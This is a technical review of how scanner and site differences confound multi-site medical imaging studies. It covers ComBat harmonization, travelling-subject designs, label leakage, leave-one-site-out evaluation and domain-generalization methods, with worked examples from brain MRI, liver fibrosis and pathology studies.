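
Scanner effects are easiest to separate from disease effects when each site scans both patients and healthy people. Suppose site A scans 90 patients and 10 healthy people, and site B scans 10 patients and 90 healthy people. Researchers can compare patients with healthy people on the same scanner, so the scanner's offset cancels. But if each site had scanned equal numbers of both groups, they could have estimated the disease effect just as precisely with little more than a third as many people.

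Researchers also have to give ComBat each person's diagnosis. If the scanners were identical and dementia thinned the region by 0.10 mm, the averages of these two sites would still differ by 0.08 mm. Without the diagnoses, ComBat would remove that gap, and the pooled patients would then look only about 0.04 mm thinner than the pooled healthy people.

Known covariates, such as age and sex, help in a similar way, because ComBat can estimate their effects within each site. This doesn't work for unrecorded covariates, and it can go wrong even for age. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) proves that a single adjustment for all sites distorts the difference between patients and healthy people if age has a different effect at each site and the two groups differ in age.

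Suppose the measured cortex thins by 0.002 mm per year at site A and 0.008 mm per year at site B, and patients at both sites are ten years older than the healthy people. Adjusting everyone for age by the average of 0.005 mm per year makes the patients look 0.03 mm too thick at site A and 0.03 mm too thin at site B. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the effect of age separately at each site, but they have no such estimate for a new hospital.

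Age can also determine where people have their scans, as at a children's hospital. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) draws two paths from age to the measurement, one direct and one through the site. For this reason, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, treat site effects as causal effects. In their simulations, when ordinary methods gave a wrong answer, theirs gave either a more accurate one or none. For the two sites in the table, their method should give no answer.

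Scanning the same volunteers at both sites, known as using travelling subjects, is the most direct way to separate scanner effects from differences between patients. If the volunteers measure 0.06 mm thinner on scanner A than on scanner B, then the scanner effect $\gamma$ is −0.06 mm, and differences between the people at the two sites account for the other −0.04 mm. Dementia may not explain all of that −0.04 mm, because the people may also differ in age, medication or other ways.

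### Nine men on twelve scanners

*Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019), a Japanese study, is the most thorough attempt to measure scanner effects and real differences between patients separately. It used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of activity, on volunteers lying still in the scanner. If the signals from two regions rise and fall together, researchers say the regions have a strong functional connection. Of the 35,778 possible connections among 268 regions, more than 30% differed significantly between sites before any correction.

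The researchers had scans of 805 people from nine sites. Of these people, 482 were healthy, 161 had major depression, 65 had obsessive-compulsive disorder, 49 had autism and 48 had schizophrenia. They also scanned nine healthy men, aged 24 to 32, at 12 sites, including the original nine, in a total of 411 sessions.

They described the strength of each connection with two equations. For a person from group $g$ (such as people with depression) at site $s$, and for a traveller $j$ at site $s$, these are

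$$y = c + m_s + r_{s,g} + d_g + e \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = c + m_s + p_j + e$$

Here $c$ is the overall average, $m_s$ is the measurement bias (the scanner effect), and $e$ is noise. The sampling bias $r_{s,g}$ is how much that site's members of the group differ from members of the same group elsewhere. The term $d_g$ is the effect of the disorder, and $p_j$ is the traveller's deviation from the average traveller.

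The researchers fitted both equations together and required each kind of bias to average zero across sites. The same nine men visited every site, so $m_s$ can be estimated from how each man's scans differ between sites. Once $m_s$ is known, the remaining terms can be estimated from the scans of patients and healthy people.

Every participant with autism came from a single site, so the researchers still could not separate the effect of autism from anything particular to that site's autistic participants. Their estimate of the disorder effect includes both.

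Each effect has 35,778 values, one per connection. Yamashita and colleagues measured the size of an effect by the standard deviation of those values.

| Effect | Standard deviation across connections |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.027 |
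| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.021 |

The scanner effect was larger on average than the effect of any of the three disorders. It was significantly larger than the effect of depression at ten of the 12 sites and larger than that of schizophrenia at seven. The sampling bias was somewhat smaller than the disorder effects but of the same order, so a correction that removes it discards real differences about as large as the ones researchers are looking for.

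Chance inflates these figures, especially for small groups. The average for 48 patients would differ a little from the healthy average even if schizophrenia had no effect on the brain. The true effects of the disorders are therefore probably smaller than those in the table, which makes the scanner effect larger by comparison.

The scanner effect also slightly resembled the disorder effects, with correlations that averaged 0.13 in absolute value and reached 0.31 between depression and one site's scanner. If the patterns had been unrelated, a model could have learned the disorder and ignored the scanner.

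The phase-encoding direction, a scan setting that determines the direction in which the image distorts, contributed most to the scanner effect, followed by the manufacturer, the type of receiver coil and the scanner model. The sites had tried to follow one protocol, but some machines or local conventions did not allow it. A standard correction for the distortion reduced the measurement bias by only 3%.

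Yamashita and colleagues also asked why the people differed between sites. If every site drew its volunteers from one population, sampling bias would be pure chance and would shrink as the number of volunteers $N$ grew. If each site drew from its own population, part of the bias would never go away:

$$\text{one population: } \frac{\xi^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{separate populations: } \sigma^2 + \frac{\xi^2}{N}$$

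Here $\xi^2$ is the variance between people and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between the sites' populations. The second formula fitted the data from healthy volunteers better and predicted the bias at a left-out site better. That is a reason to recruit a few people at many sites instead of many people at a few. But the comparison used six sites, and the difference in prediction was barely significant (P = 0.047, one-sided test).

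### How much travelling subjects help

Once the researchers had estimated the measurement bias, they could subtract it and leave the sampling bias in place. To test this, they split both datasets in half, estimated the bias from one half and subtracted it from the other. This reduced the measurement bias by 29% and increased the size of the disorder effects relative to it by 39%. ComBat improved each measure by only 3%.

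This comparison slightly favours the new method, because the same nine men served as the reference in both halves. They were all young and healthy, so the test does not show that the correction works for a 70-year-old woman with depression. About 70% of the measurement bias remained after correction, although some of that may be noise in the estimates.

The researchers then trained models on the corrected data and tested them on independent data. ComBat produced the best models for recognising depression and predicting age, but its model for schizophrenia was worse than one trained on uncorrected data. The travelling-subject method improved on uncorrected data every time, so it seems safer than ComBat, though not always better.

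Roffet, Delrieux and Patow (2022), in *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory*, reanalysed the same Japanese data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They reduced each person's connections to two summary measures and tested whether these differed between sites. For one measure, the travelling-subject correction barely changed the P value, from about $10^{-77}$ to $10^{-72}$. After ComBat, the difference between sites was no longer significant.

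Roffet and colleagues' test is partly unfair to the travelling-subject method, because it counts any difference between sites as a failure, while the method is meant to preserve real differences between each site's people. That is unlikely to explain the whole result. Yamashita and colleagues found that the scanner effect was larger than the sampling bias, so removing most of the scanner effect should have noticeably shrunk the gap between sites. The reanalysis is consistent with the method removing a modest part of the scanner effect, as the 29% figure suggests.

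### Where nobody can travel

Both teams call the method costly and slow. At ten minutes a session, the 411 sessions took nearly 70 hours of scanning, and most of the men had 46 sessions each. A consortium with 60 sites would need volunteers willing to visit all of them, or a chain of overlapping groups that each visit some of them. It would also need new visits after scanner upgrades, because the old measurements would no longer describe the scanner.

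Scanning the same people at several sites, known as using travelling subjects, cannot correct archived images if the original scanners are no longer available, and it is hard to justify for some kinds of imaging. Healthy people can safely have many MRI scans, but repeated CT scans or mammograms would expose them to radiation for no benefit. Tissue slides are easier to move between sites than people, but rescanning a slide shows only the effect of the scanner, not the effect of the laboratory's staining.

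The Japanese group ran into this limit in *Common Brain Networks Between Major Depressive-Disorder Diagnosis and Symptoms of Depression* (Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues, 2021). They trained a model to predict the severity of depression from scans at four sites that the travelling subjects had visited, then tested it at four other sites. They had no travelling subjects for the new sites, so they had to use ComBat there. The correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.58 at the training sites, where it was probably inflated, and 0.20 at the new ones. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is usually like the new sites, with no scans in the training data and no travelling subjects.

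### When the correction needs the diagnosis

Without travelling subjects (people scanned at several sites), researchers usually include the diagnosis as a covariate in ComBat so that it doesn't remove the disease effect along with the scanner effect. A hospital can't do this for patients it has not yet diagnosed.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, examined what happens when researchers ignore this. Data leakage means that information from the test set, which the model should not have, reaches the model before the test. Rearranging ComBat's last step shows how the label gets in. For a measurement $y$ from a site with shift $\gamma$ and spread $\delta$, the harmonized value is

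$$\frac{y}{\delta} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\big(\text{average expected for this person}\big) - \frac{\sigma\gamma}{\delta}$$

The expected average depends on the diagnosis. If the site's spread is 1.25 and the disease thins a region by 0.10 mm, a patient's harmonized value is 0.02 mm lower than that of a healthy person with an identical scan. This difference is tiny for one region, but a model can combine such clues to the diagnosis across thousands of measurements.

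Nieto and colleagues built datasets in which the site strongly predicted the answer. For age, they used four collections of brain scans that each covered a different age range. For sex, they used two collections, one 95% female and the other 5% female. For dementia or mild cognitive impairment, they took 100 patients and 10 healthy people from one site, and 10 patients and 100 healthy people from another. They also predicted which patients with sepsis would die, using blood tests from 20 intensive care units. Ten of the units had only one death each, and the other ten had only one survivor each.

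The study compared five approaches, all based on a version of ComBat that allows nonlinear age effects. The last row of the table shows the expected performance of a rule that uses only the site, calculated from the make-up of the groups.

| Approach | Error in age (years) | AUC, sex | AUC, dementia | AUC, death from sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonization | 6.2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harmonize all data before splitting off the test set | 3.8 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
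| Fit on training data, but use test labels to harmonize test data | 4.3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Leave the label out | 15.9 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Site alone | about 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The two approaches that used the test labels improved the results for age, dementia and sepsis, but hospitals could not use them on new patients, whose labels are unknown. Leaving the label out removed much of the signal, and for age, the model predicted roughly the average for everyone.

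The researchers propose a method called PrettYharmonize, which harmonizes each new patient's data twice, once as though the patient had the disease and once as though they were healthy, so it never uses the patient's true label. A model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model, trained on such pairs of predictions, combines them into a final answer. The idea is that the pair of predictions is informative because only harmonizing with the right label preserves the signs of disease.

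It avoids the leak, but the evidence that it finds disease is weaker than the table suggests. The test patients came from the same lopsided sites as the training patients, so a model could still score well by recognising the site. In the dementia and sepsis tests, predicting from the site alone would have beaten every method. Nieto and colleagues attribute part of the unharmonized models' success to this shortcut.

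Tests of PrettYharmonize on simulated data are somewhat reassuring. In four datasets where only the site predicted the label, it cut balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, where guessing gives 50%. In four others with a real signal and no site effect, it kept the signal almost intact. A better test on real patients would train the method on sites with unequal disease rates, then test it on patients for whom the site no longer predicts the disease.

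When Nieto and colleagues gave every site the same mix of patients, all five approaches did about equally well. The error in predicted age was between 6.0 and 6.3 years, and the AUC for dementia was always 0.71. Harmonization neither helped nor hurt in this setting. The researchers tested only ComBat-type methods and a handful of tasks, so harmonization might still help with other methods or tasks.

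Harmonizing all the data at once also makes a method look more effective than it would be on new patients, for a reason unrelated to labels. Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025), in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, fitted ComBat to data from some of 314 adolescents scanned on two scanners, then applied the result to others from the same scanners. This removed less of the difference between sites than refitting ComBat to everyone. A hospital that processes patients as they arrive should expect the weaker result.

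### What remains after adjustment

Even after a good adjustment, the site can often still be identified. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, from August 2026, measured this on brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites, using a score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier identified the site with a score of 0.95 from the features of a pretrained brain model and 0.96 from those of an untrained copy. Shrinking each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and using no model also gave 0.95. The same tiny images predicted sex with a score of only 0.33.

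Recorded differences in age, sex and diagnosis do little to explain why the site is so easy to identify. After the study removed their effects from the features, the site score kept at least 95% of its value. Islam and colleagues similarly found, in their comparison of harmonization methods, that age, sex and diagnosis together identified the site with an accuracy of only 0.22. Unrecorded differences, such as head movement, could still contribute. Nobody had scanned the same people at several of these sites, so it remains unknown how much of the difference between sites comes from the scanners and how much from the people.

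Site information can be removed from the features, but in the August 2026 study, neither of two methods for doing so significantly improved predictions of sex or autism at new sites. One method repeatedly trains a classifier to identify the site and deletes the directions in the data that the classifier used. It cut the site score in the model's last layer from 0.94 to 0.07, and the other method, ComBat, cut it to zero.

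In a model that outlines brain structures, deleting the directions that encode site from all five layers cut the Dice score at new sites from 0.84 to 0.18, and almost to zero for the hippocampus. Deleting the same number of random directions left the score at 0.83. The site directions evidently also encoded much of the anatomy.

In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) collected 5,036 slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals. They trained models to separate cancer from normal tissue, leaving out one hospital at a time for testing. To align the hospitals, they subtracted each one's average feature values from all of its slides, a step that needs no diagnoses. The accuracy of a classifier that identified the hospital then fell from 0.910 to 0.709, compared with 0.52 for always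 naming the largest hospital.

The effect on diagnosis was small and inconsistent. The table shows the average AUC over the five left-out hospitals for four ways of combining the features of a slide's patches into one diagnosis.

| Method of combining patches | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over all patches | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| Attention (ABMIL) | 0.827 | 0.836 |
| Hierarchical model (CHIME-MIL) | 0.820 | 0.827 |
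| Multi-branch attention (ACMIL) | 0.839 | 0.837 |

Only the improvement for the maximum remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers pooled all slides before calculating the AUC, no model improved significantly.

Stronger corrections also matched the variation of the features between hospitals. These cut the accuracy of identifying the hospital to below 0.59, but the hierarchical model did no better with them than with simple centring. Vanchhay and colleagues conclude that the information these corrections removed identified the hospital but had no bearing on the diagnosis.

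Centring without diagnoses has a mild form of the identification problem. Cancer made up 49% of the slides at one hospital and between 29% and 37% at the others. Like ComBat without the diagnosis, centring removes more of the cancer signal where cancer is more common. Between the hospital with 49% and the largest one, with 31%, this would misalign the slides by about 18% of the difference between cancer and normal tissue. The hospitals' case mixes were similar enough to keep the error small, but it would be larger for a specialist cancer centre.

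Some of the differences that remained after centring were probably biological. The researchers examined cells that the model mistook for cancer in normal slides from two hospitals. The errors followed the tumour-like structure of the surrounding tissue rather than an offset that a correction could remove.

ComBat did not clearly help in a test on prostate cancer either. In *Beyond Radiomics Alone*, Samaras, Agrotis and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish significant from insignificant cancers on MRI scans from several centres. The models used radiomics, hundreds of numerical measurements of a lesion's shape and texture. The researchers tested them on PROSTATEx, a public dataset from elsewhere, and scored them mainly by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of the lesions a model flags are really significant as it flags more.

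On the outside data, the best model without ComBat scored 0.722 and the two best with ComBat scored 0.714 and 0.676. None of the differences was significant. The ComBat models had better F1 scores (0.811 and 0.765, compared with 0.741). F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, both at one threshold. Samaras and colleagues describe the higher F1 scores as better calibration, but F1 does not measure whether predicted risks are correct.

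The test could hardly settle the question, because the models differed in their algorithms and choice of measurements as well as in their use of ComBat. On this scale, random guessing would score about the same as the share of significant cancers, which was 73% across both datasets. If the share in the outside data was similar, none of the models did better than guessing there.

The ADC ratio in that study needs no correction by site. It divides the water movement measured in a lesion by that in normal tissue on the other side of the same prostate. If a scanner multiplies every value by 1.2, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Because each patient serves as their own control, the ratio separates this scanner effect from differences between patients without any assumption about the site's case mix. It cannot correct scanner effects that vary across the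 image, and on its own it did worse on the outside data (0.668) than the best combined model.

### Encoding the site and using it

Defenders of unharmonized models reasonably object to much of this evidence, because a model can encode which site a scan came from without using that information in its diagnosis.

Results from the brain-outlining model support them. Its features identified the site almost perfectly, yet after training on only two sites it reached a Dice score of 0.84 at new sites. The stomach slide results also support them, as does *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, in which scaling features by hospital removed all usable site information but performance at left-out hospitals stayed flat or fell.

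The reply fails when the site predicts the disease in the training data, as it did for the pneumonia model trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* reports a similar case in brain imaging. A classifier for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder appeared to be 80% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers accounted for two levels of site effect. They add that other methods might still find signs of the disorder in the scans.

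Site decodability is therefore a poor measure of danger compared with the link between site and label. Developers can inspect that link before training by counting the cases at each site. If every site has a similar mix of patients, hiding the site from the model helps little and may remove anatomical information. If the mixes differ but overlap, developers can balance the cases within each site, or check whether the model still ranks patients from the same scanner correctly. If the mixes do not overlap at all, as in the two-site table, they need travelling subjects or patients from elsewhere, because no harmonization method can supply the missing comparison.

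## Does training at more sites protect a site that was left out?

Supporters of multi-site training expect a model trained on many kinds of scanner and patient to work even at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Researchers can check this by leaving a site out of training and testing the model on its data. How much they learn from this depends on how many sites they have.

### Counting sites instead of scans

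Suppose developers have 10,000 scans from three hospitals. They have a large sample for predicting how a model will do on new patients at those hospitals, but a sample of only three for predicting how it will do at a fourth hospital.

Take one image feature whose link with the disease varies from hospital to hospital, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ around its average. Patients within a hospital also vary, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If developers estimate the average link from $k$ hospitals with $n$ scans each, the variance of the estimate is

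$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

Adding scans at the same hospitals shrinks only the second term. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 1, 10,000 scans from three hospitals give a standard error of 0.059. With 30 hospitals, 300 scans give almost the same error (0.061), and 10,000 scans give 0.021. If $\tau$ is zero, only the total number of scans matters. The value of extra sites therefore depends on how much hospitals differ in the features the model uses.

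Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, worked out how many sites a learner needs in general. They assume that the training hospitals are random draws from a large family of hospitals, and ask for a model $h$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\text{err}_D(h) \le c\big] \ge 1-\gamma$$

where $D$ is a new hospital drawn from the same family, $c$ is the highest acceptable error and $\gamma$ is the share of hospitals where the model may fail. This is stricter than a low average error. An average error of 25% could come from a model that is perfect at three quarters of hospitals and always wrong at the rest.

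The answer depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest group of hospitals in which, for any chosen part of the group, some available model does clearly well on that part and badly on the rest. When hospitals are all very similar, the dimension is 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of sites needed grows with this dimension and can be much smaller than the number of patients needed to train a model at one site.

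Their result assumes that some available model works tolerably everywhere and that the training hospitals are a random sample. But the hospitals in public datasets are mostly those that were willing and able to share their data.

Three sites are too few even for checking a finished model. If a model fails at one hospital in five, the chance that it does well at all $k$ randomly chosen hospitals is $0.8^k$. That chance is 51% for three hospitals and doesn't fall below 5% until there are 14. Developers who choose among many candidate models need more hospitals, because the more candidates they test, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck.

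### What each kind of test can show

In pooled cross-validation, researchers mix the patients from all sites and divide them into, say, five parts. They train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. Every site contributes to every round of training, so this gives a fair estimate of performance on new patients at those sites, which is what a hospital that helped to train the model wants to know. In leave-one-site-out evaluation, researchers train on all sites but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each site, to estimate performance at a new hospital.

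Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared pooled cross-validation with leaving out one source at a time. They used 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained two kinds of neural network and two simpler models to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm. Pooled cross-validation consistently overestimated how well the models would do at a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more, as expected with only five results.

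Leave-one-site-out evaluation can't show how a model performs on a Philips scanner if every site uses Siemens scanners. The test also loses its value if researchers try many versions of a model and keep whichever does best on the left-out sites, because they have then used those sites to choose the model.

### An extraction error that pooled testing hid

*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* reports very different results from the two tests. Doctors grade liver fibrosis, or scarring, in four stages, the last of which is cirrhosis. The researchers had 460 MRI examinations from three scanners.

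| | Scanner A | Scanner B1 | Scanner B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Philips, 3 T | Siemens, 3 T | Siemens, 1.5 T |
| Examinations | 157 | 230 | 73 |
| Stage 1 (least scarring) | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| Stage 4 (cirrhosis) | 38% | 61% | 52% |

The study's two models were a deep neural network, which used a single series of contrast-enhanced images, and a random forest, which combined the votes of many decision trees. The random forest used 198 measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture from up to seven series.

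In pooled cross-validation, the forest detected cirrhosis on scanner B2 with an AUC of 0.726. When the researchers trained it only on A and B1, its AUC on B2 was 0.171, meaning it usually ranked patients with cirrhosis below those without it. Unfamiliar images can reduce a model to chance (an AUC of 0.5), but a score this far below chance suggests that the forest had learned a pattern that held on A and B1 but not on B2.

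The cause was a mistake in the software that cropped each image to the liver. For some image orientations, it placed the crop outside the liver. This left 115 of the 460 crops empty, and for each of these the software recorded 189 of the 198 measurements as zero. On A and B1, 74 of the 93 patients with empty crops had cirrhosis (80%), compared with 52% of all patients on those scanners. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn to predict cirrhosis from the zeros, but none of the 22 patients with empty crops on B2 had it.

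That rule alone nearly reproduces the strange result. None of the 38 patients with cirrhosis on B2 had zeros, so the rule's true positive rate there is 0. Of the 35 patients without cirrhosis, 22 had zeros, so its false positive rate is 0.63. A yes-or-no rule with these rates has an AUC of $(0 + 1 - 0.63)/2$, or about 0.19.

Pooled testing hid the mistake because the training data always included some of B2's affected patients, so the forest could learn what zeros meant on that scanner. When the researchers corrected the cropping, the pooled AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.568, and the AUC with B2 left out rose from 0.171 to 0.519. After the correction, the forest could barely detect cirrhosis on B2 by either test.

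To test whether this was an isolated case, the researchers deliberately corrupted the measurements of 10%, 25% or 50% of one scanner's patients, in 24 settings. The forest's pooled score never changed by more than 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the corrupted scanner was left out of training, the score fell by up to 0.090. The fall was largest when the corruption was more common in patients with advanced disease, and small in many other settings. If the zeros had indicated cirrhosis on all three scanners, leaving one out probably would not have exposed the original mistake either.

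### A score that ignores the scanner

The researchers needed a measure that would not reward a model for recognising the scanner. The usual AUC was also unreliable for early fibrosis, because only five patients on B2 were in stage 1. Before comparing the models on it, they chose a within-scanner concordance index:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_s \left(G_s + \tfrac12 T_s\right)}{\sum_s N_s}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of pairs of patients on scanner $s$ with different stages of fibrosis. $G_s$ is the number of those pairs in which the model gives the patient with more advanced fibrosis the higher risk score, and $T_s$ is the number in which the two scores are equal. The risk score is the predicted chance of stage 2 or higher plus the predicted chance of stage 4. The index is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, with ties counting half. A model that only recognised the scanner would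 give every patient on it the same score, so its index would be 0.5.

| Model | Every scanner in the training data | Test scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |
| Average of the two | 0.754 | 0.625 |

When the training data included every scanner, the network and the forest did about equally well, and averaging them looked marginally best. When the test scanner was left out of training, the network was significantly better than the forest, and averaging gave no further improvement. A team that tested only with every scanner in the training data would have had no reason to prefer the network.

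The network's index of 0.646 had a plausible range of 0.602 to 0.688. The researchers calculated this range by resampling patients within the three scanners, so it measures precision for those scanners and does not apply to a fourth. The index was 0.578 on A, 0.680 on B1 and 0.683 on B2. With only three results, a prediction interval for a new scanner needs a multiplier of 12.7, compared with 2.31 for ten results, and here it would include every possible value. The three tests were also not fully independent of development, because the researchers had used B2 as a check when they designed both models.

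### Repairs and local labels

The researchers tried to improve the forest by harmonizing its measurements with three methods that did not need diagnoses. The index was 0.561 without harmonization, 0.559 after scaling the measurements within each scanner, 0.554 after replacing them with ranks, and 0.584 after ComBat. A classifier could still identify the scanner almost perfectly after each method. Logistic regression with ComBat reached 0.643, level with the deep network, but the researchers chose that model after seeing the results.

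They also tried adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that learns to identify the scanner from the network's internal features, while the network learns to make that classifier fail. The AUC for identifying the scanner fell from 0.935 to 0.857, but the concordance index barely changed (0.646 to 0.640). Random changes to brightness, blur and noise lowered the concordance index to 0.609, although this drop could be due to chance. Across 13 sets of features, how well a set identified the scanner did not significantly predict how well it worked on a left-out scanner.

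Adversarial training has worked elsewhere. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) describes a model that competition organisers built as a baseline for finding dividing cells on tissue slides. Adversarial training improved its results mainly on scanners it had not seen, and only four of the 17 competing entries beat it. Different rates of cirrhosis may explain the disappointing liver result. If 61% of patients on one scanner have cirrhosis and 38% on another, a network can make the two groups look alike only by discarding some signs of cirrhosis.

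Adding a few labelled patients from the new scanner to the training data, between 5 and 40, helped the forest far more. With 40 from scanner A, the AUC for substantial fibrosis (stage 2 or higher) on that scanner's remaining patients rose from 0.566 to 0.773, most of the way to the 0.819 that a similar forest reached when A was fully represented. These 40 made up only 12% of the training data, since the other two scanners supplied 303 examinations. On B1, 40 local patients raised the AUC for cirrhosis from 0.576 to 0.693, but on B2 only from 0.533 to 0.595.

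### The same comparison on tissue slides

The team repeated its comparison on 25,853 small images of lymph node tissue, some containing cancer, from four hospitals. The images came from Camelyon17, the collection behind the Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the features of three foundation models, without retraining the models themselves. Phikon and Phikon-v2 were trained on tissue slides, while DINOv2 is a general image model.

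| AUC for detecting cancer | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the images | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New patients, hospitals mixed | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| New hospital | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| New hospital, after ComBat | 0.876 | 0.933 | 0.921 |

For DINOv2, the whole drop came from separating the patients. Images from one patient resemble each other, so after a random split the test set contains near-copies of training images. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, explain that the unit researchers split the data by determines whether they test on unseen patients or only on unseen samples. The same reasoning applies to sites.

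The pathology models lost little performance at a new hospital, probably because cancer changed their features in a similar way from patient to patient. The researchers measured the direction in feature space from normal tissue to cancer on one slide, then used it to rank images from another patient. The AUC was 0.842 for Phikon, 0.791 for Phikon-v2 and 0.608 for DINOv2. In the brain MRI models that Luu and Tuchinov tested, by contrast, the directions changed from dataset to dataset.

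### Specialized methods against ordinary training

Researchers call the goal of training at some sites to work at others domain generalization, and have invented many methods for it. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training images. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) also penalises differences between sites:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k} R_s + \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

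where $R_s$ is the error at site $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best at every site.

Two benchmarks from 2021 lowered expectations for such methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, which compares the methods under common rules on image collections. WILDS gathers real examples of distribution shift, including Camelyon17. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* summarises their results as showing that specialized methods rarely beat ordinary training when researchers select models fairly. Selection is unfair if researchers choose a method's settings by its results on the left-out site, because the method then looks better than it would be at a new site. Camelyon17-WILDS also tests on only one hospital, so a method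 could do well there by suiting that hospital's slides.

Newer medical studies disagree. *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (2025) describes models trained on mammograms from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus and tested on mammograms from Egypt and Sweden. Ordinary training with carefully chosen settings consistently beat IRM and VREx.

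Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, reports a more favourable result from a study of six methods. The best was Fish, which favours training steps that reduce the error at several sites at once. When grading prostate cancer on MRI scans from left-out domains, it had an average AUC of 0.678, significantly higher than the 0.613 from ordinary training. Methods of this kind also helped with assessing breast density on mammograms. However, the top score among six methods usually overstates that method's performance somewhat, and 0.678 is still low for clinical use. Yesil concludes that hospitals would still need to validate such models locally.

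Simple adjustments to the images can work as well as the specialized methods. Histogram matching changes an image's brightness values to match a reference distribution. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) applied it only to the breast, not the background. On two outside datasets, this led to significantly better classification of breast density than methods that alter an image's frequencies or MixStyle, which blends the visual styles of different training images. Density is judged largely by how bright the tissue looks, so histogram matching may be unusually well suited to it. In the heart MRI study described below, histogram matching made no significant difference.

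*A Text-Guided Lesion Mining Vision–Language Ordinal Classification Framework for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* reports tests on six public datasets of eye images, with training on five and testing on the sixth. The new method graded the disease correctly in 58.6% of cases on average, compared with 54.6% for an earlier one, so even the better method was far from usable.

### Varying the number of training sites

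To find out whether more sites help, researchers have to vary the number of sites while keeping the number of scans the same, rather than compare methods. The most thorough experiment of this kind is in *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022), which describes LOD-Brain, a network that outlines seven types of brain tissue and structure. The researchers trained it several times, each time on 1,049 scans, drawn from 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 70 datasets. As the number of datasets grew, the gap between its results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets shrank until it disappeared.

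A shrinking gap could also mean that the model got worse on familiar data, so a second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained four models, each on 1,049 scans from a different site, and every model did significantly worse at the other three sites than at its own. Models trained on 69 datasets did almost as well on the dataset left out as the single-site models did at their own sites.

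With all 70 datasets in use, performance improved with more scans per dataset but levelled off between 10 and 15. Training on almost 3,000 scans, drawn unevenly from the datasets, made the model worse.

The task suited this approach because everyone has the same brain structures, so a model can't improve its score by guessing how common a disease is at each site. The researchers took their reference outlines from FreeSurfer, a standard program, because few scans had manual ones. The scores therefore measure agreement with FreeSurfer, which makes its own mistakes on poor scans.

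Smaller experiments have shown less benefit. *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021) describes models trained on MRI scans from one to four centres to outline parts of the heart. Adding centres improved results at new ones, but not when the researchers also altered the training images at random (data augmentation), probably because the alterations already covered the ways in which those few centres differed.

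In *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), a model that maps the brain's nerve bundles was trained on 20 people, either all from one site or spread over six. The six-site version had a Dice score of 64.5 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for the one-site version. It led by 1.8 points on people from the five sites that only it had trained on, and by 1.7 points on people from the site that both had trained on. Familiarity with the test scanners therefore explains little of its small advantage.

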